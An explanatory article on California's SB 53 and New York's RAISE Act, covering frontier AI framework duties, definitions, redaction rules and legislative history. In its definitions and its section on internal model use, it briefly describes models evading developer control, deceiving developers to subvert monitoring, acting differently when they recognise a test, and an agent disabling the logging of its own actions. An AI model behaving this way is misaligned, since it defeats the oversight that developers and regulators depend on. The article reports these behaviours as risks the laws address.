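# The Duty to Publish and Follow a Frontier AI Framework in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

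## From voluntary safety policies to legal duties

California and New York have each passed a law on the catastrophic risks of the most powerful AI models. California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called by its bill number, SB 53. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Both laws require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a document describing how they manage these risks, and prohibit them from misstating whether they have followed it. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

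### Safety frameworks before the laws

Both acts center on the frontier AI framework, a company's plan for finding out whether a model has become dangerous and deciding what to do if it has. The framework works through if-then commitments, which pair a capability threshold with a safeguard. For example, a company might promise that if testers find that a model can guide a person with no laboratory training through making a dangerous pathogen (the threshold), it will not release the model until filters block such requests (the safeguard). Writing such a rule early lets the company decide what to do before it has a finished model and a launch date to defend.

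Companies wrote frontier AI frameworks before any statute required them. In finding (l) of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature explained why it was making the practice compulsory. The major developers had already made creating, using and publishing frameworks an industry best practice, it found, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Finding 8 of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that became the amended RAISE Act, contains almost the same sentence.

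The finding names no company and cites no survey, so it is better read as the legislature's reason for acting than as evidence about the frameworks. It gets some support from *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing on the bill, in which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection makes a similar complaint about model cards, the documents that developers publish when they release a model. The committee warned that model cards vary so much in detail that readers may wrongly conclude that some models are safer than others. Voluntary frameworks were also weak as public commitments because no statute specifically obliged companies to keep to them.

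### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt at a law would have required much more than publication. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the Assembly committee, developers would have had to put safety protocols in place before training began, including cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down. Before deployment, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and the bill prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen these requirements, and outside auditors would have checked compliance. If a model caused death, injury or certain other harms, penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30% for a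 repeat offense.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) opens by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and the passages that the Assembly committee reprinted repeatedly express concern for innovation. But Newsom objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He argued that regulating only these could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for not considering whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted". He wanted them based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were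 heading.

On the day of the veto, Governor Gavin Newsom announced that leaders in the field would help the state (*Los Angeles Times*, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group. Its findings, published on 17 June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), set out principles for lawmakers without arguing for or against any particular bill.

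The report, whose motto was "trust but verify", found that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency about its models. It recommended that developers publish information about their systems, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state collect reports of adverse events. It also called for independent checks on companies' safety claims. In a passage that the Assembly committee quotes, the experts cited the history of the tobacco industry as a reason to make companies' internal risk assessments public, since AI laboratories know more than anyone else about what their own models can do.

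Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took up the transparency half of that program. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explanation of the new law by a policy organization, lists what he left behind from SB 1047: the shutdown requirement, the duties before training, the annual audits and the penalties tied to computing cost. Legislators then narrowed SB 53 itself. According to the Assembly committee, late amendments

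- removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030;
- raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- took risk assessments of models in internal use out of the public disclosures and sent summaries to a state office in confidence.

Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and several other business associations opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor.

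The legislature followed the experts' report only in part. SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification because it does not mandate audits. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors but does not have to hire any. The new bill also did not resolve Newsom's complaint about size, since it selects models by the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and then reserves the heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. It did change the burden on those companies. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller developers' models may also come to pose catastrophic risks, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

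### Write, publish, comply, do not misstate

SB 53 has four core duties, and the amended RAISE Act repeats them. In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul said in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* that her state's law "builds on California's recently adopted framework".

A large developer must write a framework covering ten subjects that the statutes list, and publish it clearly and conspicuously on its website. It may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. If it does, it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

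The duty to comply lets the state enforce a developer's own framework against it. Both statutes use the words "implement" and "comply with". Both also list failure to comply with the framework as a separate ground for a civil penalty, and the state does not have to show that anyone was harmed.

No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest statement can still break the law if it was unreasonable.

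Neither act prescribes the safeguards themselves. The Assembly committee said that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and has developers explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. In the pathogen example, a company that released the model without its promised filters would violate the duty to comply. If it also said the filters were working when it knew they were not, it would violate the ban on misstatements. But if the company had never promised filters, neither act would specifically require them.

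The main weakness of this design is that a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. Both acts set some minimum by defining a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a page of general sentiments would presumably not qualify. Beyond that minimum, the legislators relied on publicity, which lets customers, journalists and lawmakers compare a weak framework with a competitor's. California's legislature wrote in its findings that collective safety would also depend on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

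### The terms both acts use

New York adopted California's core definitions nearly word for word, so one account serves for both.

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. Only large frontier developers must have a framework, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

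Catastrophic risk sets the limits of what the framework has to cover. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. "Work" here stands for development, storage, use or deployment, so a model that has never left the company can pose the risk. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

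- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statutes require both the scale of harm and an incident of a listed kind. Summaries can mislead on this point. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the casualty and damage figures alongside the three kinds of incident, as if any one of the four were enough. A model whose mistaken dosage advice killed 60 hospital patients would meet the casualty threshold, but mistaken advice is not on the list. A hacker who closely directed a model through each step of an attack would fall outside the clause on cyberattacks, because a human was supervising the model.

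Both acts also exclude some risks that would otherwise qualify. Information from a model does not count if the public can already find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The definition excludes lawful federal government activity, as well as harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of equity is not property damage, so an attack that cut a company's market value by $1 billion would not reach the threshold through that loss alone.

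A critical safety incident is an event that a frontier developer must report to the state. Four kinds qualify:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or their modification or theft, where death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
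- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

Deception is the only item on this list that requires no actual harm. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not be a critical safety incident. The condition about materially increased risk applies only to deception. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* also includes it in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the statute does not.

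### Timeline

Mondaq is reliable on the New York dates. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine on the signing of SB 53, gives California's starting date.

- **29 September 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and turns to outside experts.
- **June 2025:** New York's legislature passes the original RAISE bill. On 17 June the California experts publish their report.
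- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **19 December 2025:** Hochul signs the original RAISE bill, having agreed with legislators to replace its text.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **27 March 2026:** Hochul signs the chapter amendment that contains the final RAISE Act.
- **16 November 2026:** California sues OpenAI over an attack by its models on the AI company Hugging Face, as reported in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The claims that CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists are public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law.
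- **November 2026:** New York opens the portal through which large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.
- **1 January 2027:** The amended RAISE Act takes effect. As of late November 2026 it is not yet in force, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* confirms.

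## What California requires the framework to contain

Subdivision (a) of California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 lists ten subjects that a large frontier developer's framework must cover. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each one. This wording gives developers a lot of room, because a company can accurately describe a poor approach.

A company can describe a weak method of assessing risk without failing any standard of quality in section 22757.12. Suppose two companies have trained equally capable models. The first writes that outside virologists test each model for six weeks, and that it will not release a model that can guide a novice through certain laboratory steps. The second writes that one employee asks each model ten questions about pathogens before release. The second method is plainly worse, but both companies have described how they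 assess the risk.

An earlier draft of the bill required more detail. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version required developers to describe their protocols "in specific detail" and to set out their testing procedures and how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. The final law omits both that phrase and the reproducibility requirement. In its September analysis, the committee listed simpler disclosure requirements among the changes legislators had made to address the opposition's concerns.

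The act requires a developer to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk and then do what it has described, so how much testing it must do depends on its own framework. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) criticizes the act on this point because companies have to explain what they are doing but do not have to prove that it works. Some summaries make the final text sound stricter than it is. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says the largest developers must publish "rigorous" frameworks, but that word does not appear in the section. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes a duty to conduct assessments of catastrophic risk, but the act has no free-standing duty of that kind.

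The list does at least make it difficult for large developers to say nothing about a required topic. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online explanation of the law, one reader worried that the ban on false statements would encourage companies to avoid discussing catastrophic risk. Another replied that they could not avoid it completely, since they must publish a framework and their assessments of particular models. The first reader answered that the incentive would remain in interviews and blog posts, which seems right. But a framework that omitted the security of model weights, for example, would lack a required element, and a large developer can face a civil penalty for failing to publish a compliant framework.

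### Thresholds, mitigations and the decision to release

Element 1 covers how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices. Elements 2, 3 and 4 cover, in order, how the developer tests a model, adds safeguards and decides whether to release it.

Element 2 requires the framework to describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A compliant sentence would name a capability and explain how the company tests for it. The developer chooses the capability, the test and the result that meets the threshold. The section allows tiered thresholds but does not require tiers or numbers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI companies' safety practices, found that published frameworks sometimes lack quantitative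 thresholds.

A numerical threshold can still be lenient. In its framework of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The first uses an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, some harmless and some restricted, and requires that the model answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. The second uses MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when someone pressures it to lie. A model passes if its dishonesty rate is below 50%, so a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. This threshold is clear and outsiders could check it, but under the act xAI decides how much dishonesty is acceptable.

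The first number measures how often the model and its filters refuse to help, and the second measures a tendency to deceive, so neither directly measures a dangerous capability. Element 2 concerns capabilities, so xAI's list of capability tests, such as one on practical virology skills, fits it more closely. The company wrote that it planned to add thresholds for other benchmarks. xAI (2026) has since published a framework effective 30 June 2026, so the December figures may no longer apply.

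Element 3 covers the safeguards the developer applies based on these assessments. The framework has to connect the two, as xAI's December text did. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI had worked with outside experts to identify critical steps, such as getting around controls on restricted supplies, and it used AI-powered filters to block help with those steps. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, it relied only on its basic policy of refusing requests that show clear criminal intent. It justified this lighter safeguard by citing independent assessments in which its models performed below a human professional on realistic hacking tasks.

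The developer decides which safeguards to use and how much risk may remain after applying them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that SB 53 does not require a company to mitigate a substantial catastrophic risk, even one it has found in a system already in use. That is correct, except that the company must apply any safeguard its own framework promises for that situation.

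Under element 4, the framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments and the adequacy of its mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but excludes access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer therefore deploys a model by opening it to paying customers, but not by sending it to outside testers.

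The act does not define "extensively". One company could consider a model extensively used once its whole research staff relies on it every day, while another could count any use outside the team that trained it. The act also does not specify who makes the decision or which results should prevent a release. A framework could therefore describe a review that offers little protection, such as one in which the chief executive reads a two-page summary and may release the model regardless of its contents.

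### Outside assessors

Element 5 covers the use of third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations. An informative answer would explain what kind of assessors the company uses, when they see the model, how much access they get and whether they may publish their findings. The act does not require any of these details. The July draft was slightly more specific, since it required developers to describe "the extent to which, and how" they would use third parties.

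A framework's only sentence on the subject might be "We do not use third parties." Whether this satisfies element 5 depends on what counts as describing how a developer approaches something.

On the permissive reading it does. A company's approach to outside assessment can be to do without it, and the sentence states this accurately. The Assembly committee's summary that developers must explain "whether and how" they manage risks supports this reading, since "whether" allows for the answer no. Legislators also removed the proposed audits from the bill, and it would be odd if they had brought back compulsory outside review through a list of things to describe. (The evidence from the audits is not conclusive. They would have checked whether a company followed its protocols, while element 5 concerns the risks of models and the strength of safeguards.)

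On the strict reading, the sentence does not satisfy element 5. That element covers "using third parties", and a company that never uses them cannot describe how it does so. The July draft asked how, "if at all", a developer excluded some models from its protocol, so the drafters knew how to mark a practice as optional. The final text of element 5 has no such phrase. The California Legislature also directed that the act "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". One stated purpose was to correct reporting that was not consistent or sufficient, and a bare refusal gives the public very little to evaluate.

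The permissive reading is stronger on whether a company must hire an assessor, but the strict reading has more force on whether six words are enough. A cautious developer could address the strict reading with little effort by explaining why it relies on its own staff and what would lead it to bring in others. Neither reading would require it to change its practice.

European rules go further on third-party evaluation. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, Kodama and Chen (2026) compare SB 53 with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before its release. A signatory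 that truthfully wrote "We do not use third parties" would generally break this commitment.

The permissive reading is stronger for some of the ten elements than for others. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that nothing in SB 53 stops a company from saying, in effect, that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". This probably overstates the problem, because a company that did nothing would have no protocols to document and so would not meet the act's definition of a framework. That definition does not include using outsiders, so a refusal is easier to defend under element 5 than under elements 2 and 3. The group is still right about a company that does very little, since one simple test and one simple safeguard might be enough.

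### Weight security, incidents and governance

Element 7 covers the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, so a theft could undo the safeguards described under element 3. The framework has to address both internal parties, such as employees, and external parties, such as hackers. Weights are presumably "unreleased" until the developer gives them out. A chatbot that millions of people use through a website would therefore still be covered, because its users never receive the weights.

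xAI's framework includes the kind of sentence that element 7 calls for. The company wrote that its security was sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information, and listed encryption of the weights, access controls based on employees' roles, and real-time monitoring for unauthorized transfers. By naming an attacker, xAI gave readers something to measure the claim against. It also indicated a limit, since the sentence makes no promise about a foreign intelligence service. The act does not require developers to name any attacker. The EU Code does, according to Kodama and Chen, and its minimum covers outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and models that try to copy out their own weights.

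Element 8 requires the framework to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The July draft would have required the developer to state whom it would notify and how quickly. The final law leaves the response plan to the developer, but separately requires it to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

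The part of element 8 about identifying incidents is important because the 15-day reporting period starts at discovery, and a company with poor monitoring may never discover that a model has deceived it. The public can learn from the framework whether the company is looking for incidents. A useful description would explain which records of a model's actions the company keeps, who or what examines them, and what counts as a warning sign. But a framework that said only "employees may report unusual behavior to the safety team" would also describe a way of identifying incidents.

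Element 9 covers the internal governance meant to ensure that the company carries out all these processes. xAI wrote that it designates "risk owners", who are responsible for mitigating particular risks, and that employees can anonymously report failures to follow the framework. Other companies might use a board committee or a safety officer with the power to stop a release. The act requires none of these arrangements. The Future of Life Institute also found that some published frameworks lack clear decision authority. Without it, a reader cannot tell who would be responsible for ignoring a bad test result.

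### Risks from models used inside the company

Element 10 covers a developer's use of its own models, whether or not it sells them. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages the catastrophic risks of this use, including risks from a model that circumvents oversight. For example, an AI agent that writes software for its developer might turn off the program that records its actions. A good framework would explain how the developer would notice this and what it would then do with the agent.

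Testing whether a model evades supervision is difficult. xAI acknowledged in its framework that a model may behave differently if it can recognize a test, and said it was working on more realistic evaluations. It also listed the share of its code written by its own models among the information it might publish. That figure would show how much the company depends on its models, but not whether they evade supervision. The act does not specify which kind of measurement to use.

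The public can read how a developer tests its internal models but not the results, which legislators removed from the public disclosures. Developers instead send summaries of the results to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they communicate to the office, and SB 53 exempts these summaries from the California Public Records Act. Outsiders therefore have little means of checking whether a framework's section on internal use describes a serious program.

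### When a change counts as substantial

Element 6 covers how the developer revisits and updates the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update. The developer must also review the framework at least once a year and publish and justify material changes within 30 days.

The framework must also describe how the company decides whether it has modified a model "substantially" enough to require a new transparency report. The act does not define the word, so the company is the first to define what triggers its own duty to report. Suppose a company gives an existing model several more months of training, which makes it much better at finding software vulnerabilities, and releases it under the old name. If its framework counts only models trained from scratch as substantially changed, the company will conclude that no new report is required. The attorney general could still disagree,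 because the statute creates the duty to report, not the company's definition.

### The transparency report

A framework describes what a developer does in general, and a transparency report shows what it did with a particular model. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish one before or at the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic contents are undemanding: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output that the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large frontier developer must also summarize

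- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it conducted under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took to fulfill the framework's requirements for that model.

These summaries let a reader compare a company's commitments with what it reports having done. If a framework commits the company to outside testing of every model for biological risk, the report should show how much outsiders were involved. If it shows that they were not involved, the reader has found a possible violation without seeing any internal documents. ZwillGen, a law firm, tells its clients that the report must cover "whether" third-party evaluators were involved, but the act requires the extent of their involvement. A company that gave one contractor an afternoon with the model should therefore disclose how limited that involvement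 was.

This check is limited because a developer must summarize only the assessments conducted "pursuant to" its framework, so a company that promised few tests has few results to report. The company in the earlier example that uses no third parties could write "none" in its report without contradicting its framework. Only deployment triggers the duty to publish a transparency report, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't need one.

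Legislators also reduced what the report must contain. The July draft would have required large developers to publish the results of contractors' assessments, how much access the contractors had before release and for how long, whether they were independent, and any limits on what they could tell the public or the government. If deploying the model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would also have had to explain why it went ahead. The final act requires summaries and does not require that explanation.

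A developer can comply by including the required information in a larger document, such as a system card or model card. Anthropic was already publishing system cards that covered capabilities, safety evaluations and risk assessments when it launched models, and it describes SB 53 as making this type of practice mandatory. A system card that reported scores on mathematics and coding tests but omitted the summaries of catastrophic risk would not comply. The act encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these disclosures.

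### What a developer may redact

The redaction rule applies to both frameworks and transparency reports. Companies may redact only to protect trade secrets, safety or security, or to meet legal obligations. A company could not redact a poor test result just because it was embarrassing or might lose the company customers.

The developer must also describe and justify each redaction. For example, if a framework lists the laboratory techniques that a company's filters block, the company could remove the list on grounds of public safety, since it might help someone build a weapon. It would then have to put a note in its place explaining that it had withheld a list of techniques and why. The company probably could not delete the whole section on filters, since readers can safely know that filters exist and roughly what they are for.

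xAI reserved a somewhat wider power in its December framework, where it wrote that it may redact information to protect public safety, national security and its "intellectual property". The statute permits redaction for trade secrets, which are only one kind of intellectual property. A patented method, for instance, is not a secret, because the patent is public. If xAI removed something that was intellectual property but not a trade secret, it would need one of the other grounds in the act.

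Latham & Watkins warns that developers will have to balance disclosure against the risk of revealing sensitive trade secrets, and advises them to review documents carefully before publication. Section 22757.12 does not require developers to ask the state's permission before making redactions, but the five-year retention rule preserves the evidence in case the attorney general later questions one.

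A developer can also avoid the redaction rule by writing vaguely. One that writes only that it uses "appropriate security measures" has nothing to redact, while one that publishes a detailed description of its security and removes two sentences has to flag and justify the redaction and store the original. The rule therefore creates more work for developers that write specific frameworks.

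## New York's original bill and its replacement

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a description of how it manages catastrophic risk and to follow it. The original RAISE bill, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, also required a published document, but it prohibited a developer from releasing a model that was too dangerous, regardless of what the document said. That prohibition was removed in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, and most of the replacement text comes from California's law.

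### A standard for the model as well as the document

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill. The text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), centered on "critical harm". It defined this as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to money or property, that a large developer's use, storage or release of a model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and whose conduct, if committed by a human, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

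Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to implement a written "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to

- describe reasonable protections that, if they worked, would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm";
- describe cybersecurity protections that would do the same for theft or misuse of the model, including by sophisticated attackers;
- describe in detail how the developer tests whether a model poses an unreasonable risk;
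- enable the developer or a third party to comply with the act;
- name senior staff responsible for compliance.

The phrase "appropriately reduce" gave the state a standard for judging the document. If a company's only protection against bioweapons misuse were a line in its terms of service forbidding it, SB 53 would not require a better safeguard. Under New York's original bill, the attorney general could have argued that such a line did not appropriately reduce the risk, and that the company therefore had no safety and security protocol as the bill defined the term.

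In its testing procedure, the developer also had to examine whether someone could misuse or modify the model, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software, or use it to build another frontier model, and whether the model could evade control.

Two further duties did not depend on the protocol. The developer had to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", so a company with an excellent protocol but ineffective safeguards would have broken the law. It also could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if it had fully followed its protocol. The attorney general could have sought an injunction to stop a release, as WSKG's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill* (2025) noted.

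The ban covered some internal use as well as release, because the June text defined "deploy" to include using a model, with exceptions for training, developing and evaluating models or complying with the law. A company that never sold a dangerous model but used one to run its own accounting systems would therefore have been deploying it. The replacement adopted California's definition, under which a company deploys a model only by making it available to a third party.

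The bill did not define an unreasonable risk. Suppose tests showed that a model doubled a trained biologist's chance of making a dangerous pathogen, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. One court might call any such increase unreasonable because so many people could die, while another might weigh it against the model's value for vaccine research and allow the release. The bill did not require a state agency to approve a model before release, so the developer would have made this judgment first, and the attorney general could then have challenged it.

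### Test records and access for the attorney general

The original bill also gave the state evidence it could use to challenge a developer. It required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep the records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. To replicate a test of virology knowledge, for example, another laboratory would need the questions, the settings, the number of attempts and the scoring method, so a note that the model scored low would not have been enough. The bill required this recording only "as and when reasonably possible", and it did not require developers to publish the records.

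The public version of the protocol could omit trade secrets, private information about employees or customers, and details that might endanger public safety. The attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services could request a fuller copy, in which only federal law could justify redactions. For example, a company could have left its list of blocked laboratory techniques out of the public version but not out of the attorney general's copy.

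This access covered the protocol but did not expressly extend to the test records, so the attorney general would presumably have needed ordinary investigative powers to get them. The replacement omits both the replication requirement and the right of access, although the state's new AI office may make rules requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

### "Implement" without "comply with"

The June text required developers to implement their protocols but did not explicitly require them to comply with those protocols. Dayen, writing in *The American Prospect*, described the original protocol as something developers had to "comply with", but the bill used that phrase only for the requirements of the law itself.

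The difference may be small in many cases. "Implement" ordinarily means to put into effect, and a developer that never ran a promised test would struggle to claim it had implemented its protocol. But the duty applied before deployment. If a company had promised monthly checks for misuse, set them up, released the model and canceled the checks after three months, the state would have had to argue that implementing a protocol includes continuing to follow it, or that the company no longer had appropriate safeguards.

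The replacement, which the New York State Senate printed in January 2026, closes this gap by adding the words "comply with", making it clearer that developers must follow their own frameworks. It also removes the original bill's ban on deployment, which limited how dangerous a deployed model could be.

This exchange made the law stricter for some companies and looser for others. Suppose a developer promises six weeks of outside testing, stops after two, and releases a model that turns out to be harmless. Under the June text, the state could have argued that the developer had not fully implemented its protocol, but the ban on dangerous releases would not have applied. Under the replacement, the broken promise is clearly a violation. Now suppose a developer's tests show that its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and its framework doesn't specify what to do next. The June text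 would have prohibited releasing that model without safeguards, but the replacement contains no such prohibition.

The rule on false statements changed in a similar way. The original bill barred developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents it required. If a safety director told reporters, without checking, that outside experts had tested a model as the protocol promised, when they had not, the state would have had trouble proving that the director knew the claim was false. The replacement requires no proof of knowledge, and its exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith probably wouldn't cover an unchecked claim about safety.

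The new rule also covers statements about catastrophic risk that are unrelated to any required document. It does not, however, mention misleading omissions, which the June text expressly prohibited. An omission can still make a statement misleading, but the new rule is harder to apply to a company that stays silent.

### Industry's objections

In May 2025, before the bill passed, the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and other technology groups wrote to legislative leaders objecting to a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025). The bill did regulate in advance, since the safeguards duty and the ban both applied before any harm had occurred. Gounardes defended this approach by comparing the bill to requiring seatbelts and airbags in cars, according to the New York State Senate's *Sen.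 Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025).

The AI Alliance (2025), an association of open-source AI developers, warned of a "de facto ban" on large open-source models in New York. Anyone can download and alter an open model, so its developer cannot see how people use it or restore a filter that someone has removed. A safeguard that satisfies the law in a hosted chatbot might therefore do little to satisfy it in an open release. The association overstated the effect on models that would be harmless without filters, since releasing them creates no unreasonable risk. But its prediction was probably right for models that become dangerous without filters, and supporters of the bill would have considered a ban on those a success.

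Five days after the bill passed, Hedger (2025), writing on behalf of NetChoice, asked Hochul to veto it in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*. He argued that lawmakers don't hold a car manufacturer liable when a driver speeds, and that the bill would punish AI developers for "unforeseen, creative misuses". The bill's text does not support the second claim. Harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm.

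The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) claimed that the bill would eliminate the legal protections developers use to manage liability for third parties' actions. The final version had no such clause and expressly let developers argue that someone else was responsible.

Hedger's complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. He called terms such as "unreasonable risk" and "appropriately reduce" "perilously ambiguous" for a technology with almost unlimited uses. Courts apply reasonableness standards in many fields, but they can usually compare a defendant's conduct with settled professional practice. Frontier developers had little settled practice in 2025, so a company could not easily know before a release whether it was safe from a lawsuit.

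Some objections to the original bill also apply to its replacement. Hedger argued that requiring companies to describe how they reduce harm compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and the new law also requires such descriptions. The AI Alliance called the amount of computing used in training a bad proxy for risk, and the new law still uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

### The governor's rewrite

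Hochul did not act on the bill until December. New York governors cannot edit a bill, but they can agree to sign it if legislators promise to pass changes afterward. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that these changes, called chapter amendments, can be as minor as technical corrections. Hochul used one to replace the whole law. On 9 December, she sent legislators a marked-up copy that crossed out the entire bill and substituted nearly all of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

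*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, the article by Lapowsky that broke the story, quoted a source who summed up the governor's message as "Take it or leave it." Another complaint was that SB 53, which its supporters meant as a minimum, would become the most any state required. Bores made this argument publicly. He called California's law a "good first step" and defended the deployment ban by pointing to tobacco companies, which learned that cigarettes cause cancer but denied it and kept selling them.

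Both sides pressed the governor. Leading the Future, a political committee funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, ran an advertisement that week attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. Dayen reported that the investor Ron Conway and the trade group Tech:NYC had held fundraisers for Hochul. Bores had also held one, which raised $250,000. On 12 December, parents asked Hochul to sign the bill as passed, in a letter that the Tech Oversight Project (2025) published. Some of them had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media.

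One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources guessed that the political committee had scared Hochul. Her spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions. Because money came from both sides, the fundraisers are weak evidence of her motives. She did acknowledge that President Trump's executive order of 11 December against state AI laws was part of her decision-making, WSKG reported.

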